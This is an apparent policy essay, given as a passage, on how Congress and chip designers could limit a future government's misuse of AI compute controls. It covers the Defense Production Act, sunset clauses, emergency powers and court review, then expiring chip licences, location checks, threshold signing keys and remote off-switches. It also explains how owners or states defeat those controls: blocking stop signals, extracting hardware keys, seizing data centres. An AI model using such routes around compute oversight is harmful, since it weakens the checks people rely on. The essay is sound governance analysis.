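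This is the closest allies have come to jointly resisting American use of a chokepoint. But the Dutch government is defending its own right to decide what ASML sells, and has not proposed sharing that decision with anyone.

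## Legal limits on reuse

Congress could restrain a president more directly than allies can, by writing limits into the statute that creates an AI control. Legislators have already tried most of the likely limits in laws on emergency powers, surveillance and official records, with mixed results.

The results depend a lot on who holds office. An opportunist misuses a power when it is easy, but wants legal cover and expects to answer to courts and voters. A would-be autocrat means to stay in office whatever courts and voters decide, so needs legal cover much less.

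### Narrow purposes

A statute can list what officials may use a register for and forbid every other use. This blocks quiet reuse by other agencies, such as a tax office that wants to see a critic's cloud bills. The ban has to override other laws, because police could otherwise get the records with an ordinary court order.

Germany bans other uses of the data from its motorway toll for lorries, which began in 2005. Toll cameras photograph the lorries, but nobody may pass on, use or seize the data under any other law. In 2013 police were hunting a driver who had shot at hundreds of vehicles on the motorways. They couldn't use the toll data, so they set up their own number-plate readers and caught him that way. The ban held in a case where most people would have wanted an exception, but it didn't stop the police from building a second system.

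A president can also stretch the DPA's purpose. The Act serves only "national defense", but that term includes energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that, weeks before the midterm elections, the administration used the Act to give $42 million to a gas pipeline supported by a Republican congressman in a very close race. The congressman joined two Cabinet secretaries for the announcement. The administration had earlier set aside up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants.

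This was probably lawful, since Republicans in Congress had provided the money with such projects in mind. But a purpose that covers both missiles and household electricity bills excludes very little. A compute register limited to "national security" would have the same weakness, and limiting it instead to finding training runs above a stated size would make it harder to justify using it for anything else.

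### Public criteria

Published criteria work best against favouritism. If officials approve only one of two models with the same test results, everyone can see the unequal treatment. The Atlantic Council wants the criteria to specify which capabilities trigger a review and what separates "a patchable bug from a national-security emergency". They should also cover how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.

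Officials can still enforce public criteria selectively. Klubrádió, a Hungarian station critical of Orbán, lost its frequency under published rules, and the European Commission said Hungary had applied them in a discriminatory way. A long rulebook makes selective enforcement easy, because almost every developer will have broken some rule. An AI statute would therefore need a short list of criteria, and officials would have to publish their approvals as well as their refusals, because nobody can check for equal treatment from the refusals alone.

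### Written findings

An official who has to sign a finding commits to a reason, and a court may later conclude that the reason was false. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying it would help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2019 that this reason "seems to have been contrived", and the administration then dropped the question.

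The Court could do this because federal agencies normally have to give genuine reasons for what they do. The export law that Commerce used against Anthropic exempts most decisions from that kind of review. A written finding under that law might embarrass officials, but a company could hardly challenge it in court unless Congress also removed the exemption.

A president can easily write a finding that nobody else has to agree with. To fund the gas pipeline, President Trump only had to determine that gas capacity was essential to national defence.

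Presidents can sometimes avoid telling Congress as well. The DPA requires notice before the government lends more than $50 million, but lets the president waive that requirement in a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service reports that the pending DPA Modernization Act would abolish the waiver. The same bill would also drop a rule that purchases and subsidies above $50 million need an act of Congress, so legislators could no longer block them by withholding approval.

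### Powers that expire

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It targets political inheritance by requiring a later Congress to decide whether the new president should have the power too.

The DPA has had a sunset clause since 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress has renewed the act's provisions at least 53 times, or about once every 17 months. In the past 40 years it has let them lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. A few provisions never expire, including the one that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying an order.

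The Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law extended it to December 11. *Division A*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of that law, covers the extension in one sentence, which mentions no changes to the Act. The Senate passed the whole package 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Anyone who wanted to limit the use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) against AI companies would have had to hold up funding for the entire government. Yet the issue was in the news. Later that month, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Trump was naming the DPA among the laws that could rein in AI threats. Experts warned that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models.

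The DPA Modernization Act would renew the powers until September 2031 and narrow some of them, but it had no Senate version by August. Representative Warren Davidson also proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026). The powers will lapse on December 11 unless Congress extends them again.

A president may be able to keep using a power after Congress lets it expire. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. It expired on June 12, 2026, the day Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. But on March 17 a court had approved a year of surveillance, and the Brennan Center explains that this approval stays valid until March 2027.

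The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that, six days before the expiry, two Senate committee chairs asked the administration to plan for the gap by drafting an executive order authorizing surveillance "if necessary". An order like this might lack the safeguards that Congress had attached to Section 702, such as court approval of the rules for searching the data.

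The law behind export controls expired in 2001, and President George W. Bush kept the controls in force by declaring an emergency under IEEPA. Presidents renewed that emergency for 17 years, until Congress passed the current export law, whose main powers have no expiration date.

A sunset clause can remove the limits on a power but leave the power in place. To prevent this, Congress could specify that when an AI licensing law expires, no other law authorizes the same controls. A president who kept using those controls would be acting against Congress's will, the situation in which Justice Jackson thought presidential power was weakest.

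Individual orders can expire too, which stops a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect. But officials can renew them out of habit. The US health secretary declared a public health emergency over opioids in October 2017. The declaration lasts only 90 days unless renewed, and successive secretaries renewed it for years.

The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders against AI models lapse after 30 days unless the government has new evidence. This is a better rule, but new evidence against an AI model is easy to find because researchers keep discovering new jailbreaks. Someone other than the official who issued the order would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

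### Approval instead of a right to object

In the 1970s a Senate committee discovered that the United States had technically been in a state of emergency since 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president could still declare an emergency and renew it every year, but the two houses could end it by a vote the president could not veto.

The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) removed Congress's power to end a national emergency without facing a presidential veto. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Rai Chadha remain in the country after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives used a legislative veto to overrule them. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president. In 1985 Congress therefore amended the National Emergencies Act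 of 1976 so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president can now continue an emergency with the support of 34 of the 100 senators. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Under the original Act, the votes of both houses alone would have ended the emergency. Congress tried again later that year and failed in the same way.

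Presidents have kept an emergency over Iran in force since 1979. Congress did pass a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed it.

A friendly majority can also prevent a vote. The Act's timetable for considering a resolution is counted in calendar days, and in March 2025 the House decided that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada and Mexico.

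If an order instead lapsed unless both houses approved it, the president would need a majority in each. This would be a serious obstacle for President Trump from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. It would be a much weaker limit when the president's party controls the legislature. In March 2020, for example, Orbán's two-thirds majority let the Hungarian government rule by decree with no end date.

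A frightened legislature may approve too much even when the government isn't hostile. France's government can declare a state of emergency for 12 days, after which only parliament can extend it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the emergency six times, to almost two years, and then wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. While the emergency was in force, officials used it to confine 24 climate activists to their homes during a United Nations conference.

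### Courts that rule in time

Courts can rule quickly when the government needs their approval before it acts. In June 1971 the Nixon administration sued to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A judge temporarily halted publication on June 15, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper on June 30. The case took less time than the Fable 5 shutdown, which Anthropic would have had to sue to challenge.

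Anthropic has suggested that temporary orders against a model should lapse unless a court upholds them. This would block orders that officials can't defend, including most acts of petty revenge. American federal courts already have a comparable rule for their own emergency orders, which normally lapse within 14 days if a judge issues them without hearing the other side.

The company has to take part in the hearing, though. The surveillance court that approved the Section 702 programme usually hears only the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications, although the government often amended applications before the court ruled. In an AI case, the company's lawyers would need security clearances to see and answer classified evidence.

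Officials could still avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order and issuing a new one later. Judges can sometimes decide the case anyway if the government seems likely to repeat its conduct, but a company that has its product back may not want to keep litigating.

### Separating evaluation from restriction

The Atlantic Council proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security restrict an AI model only after CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, has evaluated it and issued a written finding. An official who wanted to punish a company would then need help from technical staff with professional reputations to protect.

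A similar arrangement failed at the US border in 2020. Public health law lets the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) bar people from entering the country to keep out a disease. The Associated Press reported that the CDC's experts saw no valid health reason to turn migrants away and refused to support such an order. Vice President Mike Pence told the agency's director to issue it anyway, and the director did. Border officials used the order about 2.8 million times. It lasted until May 2023, more than two years into the next presidency, partly because a court blocked an earlier attempt to end it.

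CAISI would be at least as exposed to pressure. Both it and the Bureau are part of the Commerce Department, so the same secretary would oversee the finding and the restriction. The Atlantic Council also notes that CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director.

Congress could try moving the evaluators into a congressional office, but the Supreme Court has held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Giving the evaluators a binding veto over the Commerce Department might violate that rule, whereas a judge could hold the veto with less legal risk.

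Safety also suffers if companies stop volunteering information because it might lead to a ban. To avoid this, the Atlantic Council would not base review thresholds on what companies choose to disclose.

### The Fable 5 shutdown under the proposed rules

The Atlantic Council published its proposals in July 2026 in response to the Fable 5 shutdown of June 12 to July 1. The table applies them to that case.

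| Proposed rule | When it would have applied | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public criteria for restricting a model | Before June 12 | Outsiders could have checked whether Amazon's jailbreak met the threshold |
| Written CAISI finding | June 12, before the letter went out | A delay of hours or days, unless the secretary pressed CAISI to sign |
| Finding sent to four congressional committees within 48 hours | By Sunday evening, June 14 | Legislators could have questioned officials, but not ended the order |
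| Expiry after 30 days without new evidence | July 12 | None directly, because the order ended first |

The expiry rule might still have changed the negotiations. Anthropic made its commitments while facing an order with no end date. With a 30-day limit, it could have refused to make them and expected its models back eleven days later than it got them. But it might have agreed anyway, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and officials could have threatened to renew the order.

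The proposal most likely to have prevented the shutdown would require officials to find "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access. Read literally, it would have blocked the order, because officials were worried about attacks the jailbreak might make possible, and nobody has publicly reported an actual attack. It would also stop officials from suspending access to a truly dangerous model until the damage had begun. Congress would probably have to include imminent harm too, and officials could have claimed in June that harm was imminent.

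Another gap is that the wording covers orders to "suspend public access to a deployed model", whereas Commerce's letter restricted only foreigners' access. Government lawyers could have argued that the rule didn't apply, even though everyone lost access. A statute would need to define such orders by their practical effect.

The proposals also would not have changed what happened to OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Because there was no order, officials would have had nothing to justify or renew. Congress could partly close this gap by requiring officials to report every request to delay or restrict a model.

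The administration could have adopted the public criteria without waiting for Congress, by including them in its August review framework and publishing it.

### Governments that ignore the law

Legal limits also restrain opportunistic presidents, who push a power as far as the law allows, despite the common objection that limits restrain only law-abiding governments. President Trump dropped the census citizenship question after losing in court, and he vetoed the resolutions against his border emergency rather than trying to ignore them. Opportunistic presidents can still do a great deal of damage, and tighter laws reduce it.

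Would-be autocrats often want a legal basis for their actions, at least at first. Erdoğan dismissed Turkey's central bank governor only after decrees had removed the governor's fixed term. Changing the law first delays a leader, and the Senate's 60-vote rule could delay an American president for years unless an older legal power already allowed the action.

A clear legal limit can achieve little if the same constitution provides a way around it, as Germany's Weimar constitution did. Article 48 let the president issue emergency decrees, and parliament could cancel them by majority vote. When parliament cancelled one in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and reissued the decree. In February 1933 Hitler's government used the same article to suspend civil liberties. An American president can't dissolve Congress, but can veto its resolutions.

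Laws can also restrain the companies whose help a president needs. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency asked telephone companies for their customers' calling records without a court order. Qwest refused because it thought the request was illegal, according to its former chief executive's lawyer. Other large companies reportedly complied. Customers sued companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance, but Congress gave those companies immunity in 2008.

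When Section 702 lapsed in 2026, commentators again expected some companies to hesitate for fear of lawsuits, even though Congress had already provided that the companies' immunity would continue for existing orders.

Congress could use fear of liability to protect AI companies from improper orders. The Defense Production Act shields a company from liability even if the order it obeys is invalid. An AI statute could instead shield a cloud provider only if the order came with the required finding and, after a few days, a judge's approval. The provider would then have a financial reason to refuse an improper order.

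Private lawsuits for damages would deter officials and companies more reliably than criminal penalties, because a president can pardon federal crimes but can't cancel a private claim. However, a cloud provider's fear of lawsuits would not stop officials who could switch off the chips without its help.

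## Technical limits on reuse

A law that rewards a company for refusing to cooperate won't protect it if officials can switch off its chips without its help. Some engineers therefore want to build limits into the chips so that whoever inherits the controls can't easily expand those controls. Most of these designs have not been built, and they would probably slow a hostile government down rather than stop it.

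### Four mechanisms, from mild to severe

The mildest mechanism is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key the manufacturer put inside, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer.

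Network delays make location checks on chips less precise. The research centre CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). O'Gara and colleagues hope reliable checks would let governments apply export controls to fewer countries. A hostile government would learn little about large data centres from the checks, but it might use them to find a small laboratory or newsroom that runs its own chips.

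A stricter version, region locking, stops any chip that can't prove it is near an approved server. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes this as less open to abuse than licences for individual chips, because the server operators can block an area but not a single owner within it. They could still target a company that has the only data centre in an area by blocking that area.

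Usage reports are more intrusive. The chip records how much computation it does, and perhaps what data it processes, and the owner passes some of this to a regulator. A hostile government could learn what a rival's supporters are building months before release.

An operating licence lets a chip run only while it holds a signed permission, which can have an expiry date or a budget of operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the budget version, in which a chip that has used up its budget shuts down or slows sharply until a central authority renews the budget. The chip can check the signature without an internet connection. If each chip needs its own licence, a hostile government can stop one company by ignoring its renewal requests.

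Remote disabling would let officials stop a chip at once, but an owner can block the stop signal by unplugging a cable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off-switch, so disabling chips faster requires shorter licences.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which disables part of it when the licensed allowance runs out. Ansari calculates that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of a leading chip. If licences lasted a few hours, a hostile government could stop a critic's data centre the same day by refusing to renew them.

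### Proving a fact without handing over the data

As with older registers, the most dependable limit is to collect only what a stated check needs.

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small "guarantee processor" that can monitor everything going in and out. For a location check, the guarantee processor would contact the servers itself, measure the delay and report only that the chip is in a permitted area.

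Proving how much computing power went into a model takes more steps:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs and attaches a signed receipt to the result.
2. The next chip to use that result passes the receipt on with its own.
3. When training ends, the processors add up the receipts back to the random starting weights, without counting anything twice. Suppose three clusters contributed 4, 3 and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> in total.
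4. They sign a single statement that the total was below 10<sup>26</sup>. The regulator never sees the exact total, the data or the model.

A company could also prove that it had not secretly trained a larger model. Its receipts would have to account for the full capacity of all its chips and show that none of it was used to train one.

This method keeps the answers private but doesn't limit what a government can ask. Receipts can carry digital fingerprints of the training data, and Petrie and colleagues think chips might one day verify that a developer trained a model to follow a particular "constitution". A government that wanted compliant models could demand proof that a developer had used none of a certain newspaper's articles, or had trained the model on an official constitution. That proof would be enough for its purpose, even if it revealed nothing else about the model.

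*International Security Applications* argues that owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. But refusal protects an owner only if the chips keep running afterwards. If the chips need a licence to run and the licence depends on the proof, a company that refuses loses its computing power.

Some questions, such as whether a model is safe, are also too vague for a chip to check, so an inspector would have to read the detailed receipts. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. The technology could reduce what a compute register contains, but it wouldn't replace the register for some years.

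### Splitting the signing key

A chip accepts a licence or a new rule only if the right digital signature is attached. Whoever holds the signing key therefore controls the chip, and *Resourced Authority* (2026) treats the key as the governing authority. A threshold signature splits the key among several parties so that none of them can authorize a change alone.

A straight line can illustrate how the key is split. Suppose the secret key is 7. Someone picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. Three parties each receive one point on it: 11 at *x* = 1, 15 at *x* = 2 and 19 at *x* = 3. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the key at *x* = 0. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could have any slope. A scheme that requires three parties to recover the key uses a parabola instead of a line.

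Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. In a threshold signature, each party uses its share of the key to compute part of the signature. The parts combine into an ordinary signature that the chip can check, without anyone having to reassemble the key.

If *k* of *n* parties must sign to renew a chip's licence, then any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chip by refusing. For a given *n*, requiring more signatures therefore reduces the number of refusals needed to stop it.

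*International Security Applications* suggests requiring every approving state to sign any new restriction, while letting a licence from any one of them keep a chip running. A captured government could then tighten the rules or stop a critic's chips only if every other approver agreed. But it could still license a dangerous project of its own.

The identity of the signers also matters. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority decode them. As a safeguard, the government planned to split each decoding key between two agencies. It chose one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, so people who worked for the president would have held both halves.

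### Open designs and fixed functions

An official could try to hide a new function in a software update for a single company's chips. Open designs make this harder because the manufacturer publishes the code of the chips' built-in software (firmware), and outsiders check that the chips are running that code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this kind of outside verification a requirement.

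Designers could make chips reject any update that has not appeared in a public log, much as some web browsers reject unlogged versions of the certificates that identify websites. Checking the physical circuits is harder because someone has to take sample chips apart. Openness can reveal a change, but it does not prevent one that the law allows.

A fixed function gives stronger protection. If the manufacturer builds a chip that can report its approximate location and do nothing else for the regulator, no later update can turn it into a chip that needs a licence. The drawback is that nobody can repair a security flaw remotely or respond to a new danger. A compromise is to allow only updates that loosen the rules. *International Security Applications* points out that this needs no special technology, because owners who are free to refuse updates will install only those that benefit them.

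Ideally a chip would accept new rules but permanently reject certain kinds, such as a kill switch. The original guarantee-processor idea included this, but Petrie and colleagues now think it is probably infeasible, at least at first. Engineers would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a precise formal language and enforce the definitions with firmware that nobody could ever correct. Even then, the people who set the rules might not agree to limit their own power.

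They conclude that a chip that can verify claims but can't be forcibly updated would best keep the spirit of the original idea. This is a significant concession, since they want flexible controls.

### When the licence lapses

Suppose a hostile government captures a body that issues 90-day chip licences. What happens next depends on what the designers programmed the chips to do when a licence expires.

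| Situation | Chips stop at expiry | Chips keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Captured body ignores a critic's renewal | The government gains: the critic's chips stop | The critic gains: nothing happens |
| Captured body favours its own project | The government gains: it renews its own licence | The government gains: it needs no licence |
| Body is deadlocked or has closed | Whoever can restart it gains, because every owner needs its signature | Owners gain |
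| Honest body wants to stop a reckless developer | The public gains, after up to 90 days | The developer gains, because it can block a stop signal |

If chips stop working when their licenses expire, a licensor can abuse its power simply by not renewing them, so there may be no order for a judge to review. Letting chips keep running after expiry prevents this abuse, but it also takes away most of an honest regulator's power over smugglers and reckless developers. Neither design restrains the government's own projects.

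Several designs fall between the two. Ansari describes a scheme that slows unlicensed chips to 1% of their normal speed, but for a company serving paying customers, that would be nearly as bad as a shutdown.

A better fallback would let small clusters run anything and let previously approved models run forever. *International Security Applications* compares these permissions to a bill of rights. A critic's company could then keep selling its existing model but could not train a larger one. The fallback's designers expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

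Another option is to let a majority of the approving states extend the current rules when the states can't agree on new ones. With only three states, two could still threaten to withhold the extension unless the third gave in. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. The designers suggest that signing devices could number everything they sign, so no state could approve two conflicting rules, but the designers have not worked out the details.

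Licences could also overlap. If the body issued 180-day licences every 90 days, a company that was denied renewal would still have at least 90 days to go to court. But any notice period long enough to protect a critic also delays an honest regulator in an emergency, and a reckless developer could use the same 90 days to finish training.

Whether chips should keep running or expire without renewal should probably depend on where they are. An honest government can send police and court orders to a data centre at home, so it gives up less by letting chips there keep running. Its own citizens are also the most likely targets of a hostile successor. Expiry is more useful for smuggled chips abroad, which the government can't reach in those ways. But foreign customers would then depend on Washington for every renewal, and the June order against Anthropic is unlikely to have made them more willing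 to accept that.

### How close the technology is

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. The ratings that matter most here are these:

| Technique | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by software | Near-term | A few dozen trusted servers, costing under $1 million over several years |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | Tamper-resistant counters |
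| Private proofs about large training runs | Requires research and development | Secure hardware that covers thousands of chips at once |
| Expiring licences and off-switches | Requires research and development | Protection against a state with physical access |
| Several parties jointly approving a training run | Speculative | Any prototype, and a plan for signers who don't respond |

The off-switch is closer to working than the system for sharing control of it. A government that builds these controls as soon as it can may therefore be able to use them for some years before shared control, the main technical limit on that power, is ready.

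Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread widely enough. The total of five and a half to eight years is longer than a presidential term, so a hostile president starting from nothing probably couldn't use them before the next election. A president who inherited chips with updateable guarantee processors might need only a firmware update and the required signatures.

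### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring a fairly mild form of chip tracking. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the bills needed to be included and that congressional leaders could release the text within days. Congress had not passed the package as of December 5.

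A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether anyone has diverted them. Commerce could choose software, hardware or periodic inspections as the mechanism. The requirement doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

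Rehman thinks the bill is too weak, partly because owners could hide evidence before a scheduled inspection. But its wording usefully limits later governments, because Commerce must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the law takes effect. If that phrase stays in the bill, a future secretary would struggle to use the same provision to impose expiring licences, which are not yet feasible. However, the bill introduced in 2025 also directed Commerce to study further mechanisms, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, so its sponsors have at least considered something stronger.

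Without waiting for the law to require it, Nvidia announced on November 30 that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates chips' locations from server data and signal delays. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The company can change its contract terms without a vote in Congress, and a president could press it to do so.

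### Whether it is a mandated vulnerability

Critics argue that any mechanism that lets outsiders inspect or stop a chip is a security hole required by law. Ball raised this objection to processors that report on chips. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". If every advanced chip has the same mechanism, anyone who steals the signing key or finds one flaw could threaten hospitals, banks and the military at once.

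The Clipper chip is an example of how building police access into encryption can add a risk for honest users without reliably controlling dishonest ones. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the police access, and the government later gave up on the project.

The chip industry's trade association raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

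The designers reply that their mechanisms would be open to inspection, unlike a backdoor, which depends on secrecy. If the key is split, a thief would have to steal several shares. The guarantee-processor design keeps the system that destroys secrets when someone opens the case entirely separate, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The designers also expect governments that fear AI to impose some form of oversight anyway, probably with less privacy.

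This reply works well for location checks and private proofs, as long as they can't stop a chip. Someone who breaks a location check learns roughly where a chip is. The reply is much weaker for licences, because they are designed to stop chips. Even flawless security would not protect against a hostile government that lawfully holds the key.

### Court orders, new chips and soldiers

A government can order people to change the software, as the FBI tried to make Apple do in 2016. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after Britain reportedly ordered it to provide access. Splitting a signing key among several people helps only if enough of them live where the government can't compel them.

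If existing chips can't be changed, a president with a friendly Congress could require Nvidia, an American company, to make its next generation of chips accept licences. At the industry's current growth rate, new chips soon provide most of the world's computing power, so a fixed function in the old ones would protect their owners for only a few years.

Someone with physical possession of the hardware can defeat many of the remaining protections. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. Those keys let a computer prove what software it is running, and Nvidia's secure mode relies on processors of this kind. A sealed case would make such attacks harder, but Petrie and colleagues want a case that resists even determined states, and that could take years to develop.

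Soldiers who seize a data centre also get chips with valid licences. If the licences need foreign signatures, the government could use the chips until the licences ran out, perhaps for three months.

Most of today's chips have no mechanism that would let a licensing body stop them remotely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that these chips will stay in use through a long transition, even if every new chip has one. A government that seized the older chips could run them without anyone's signature.
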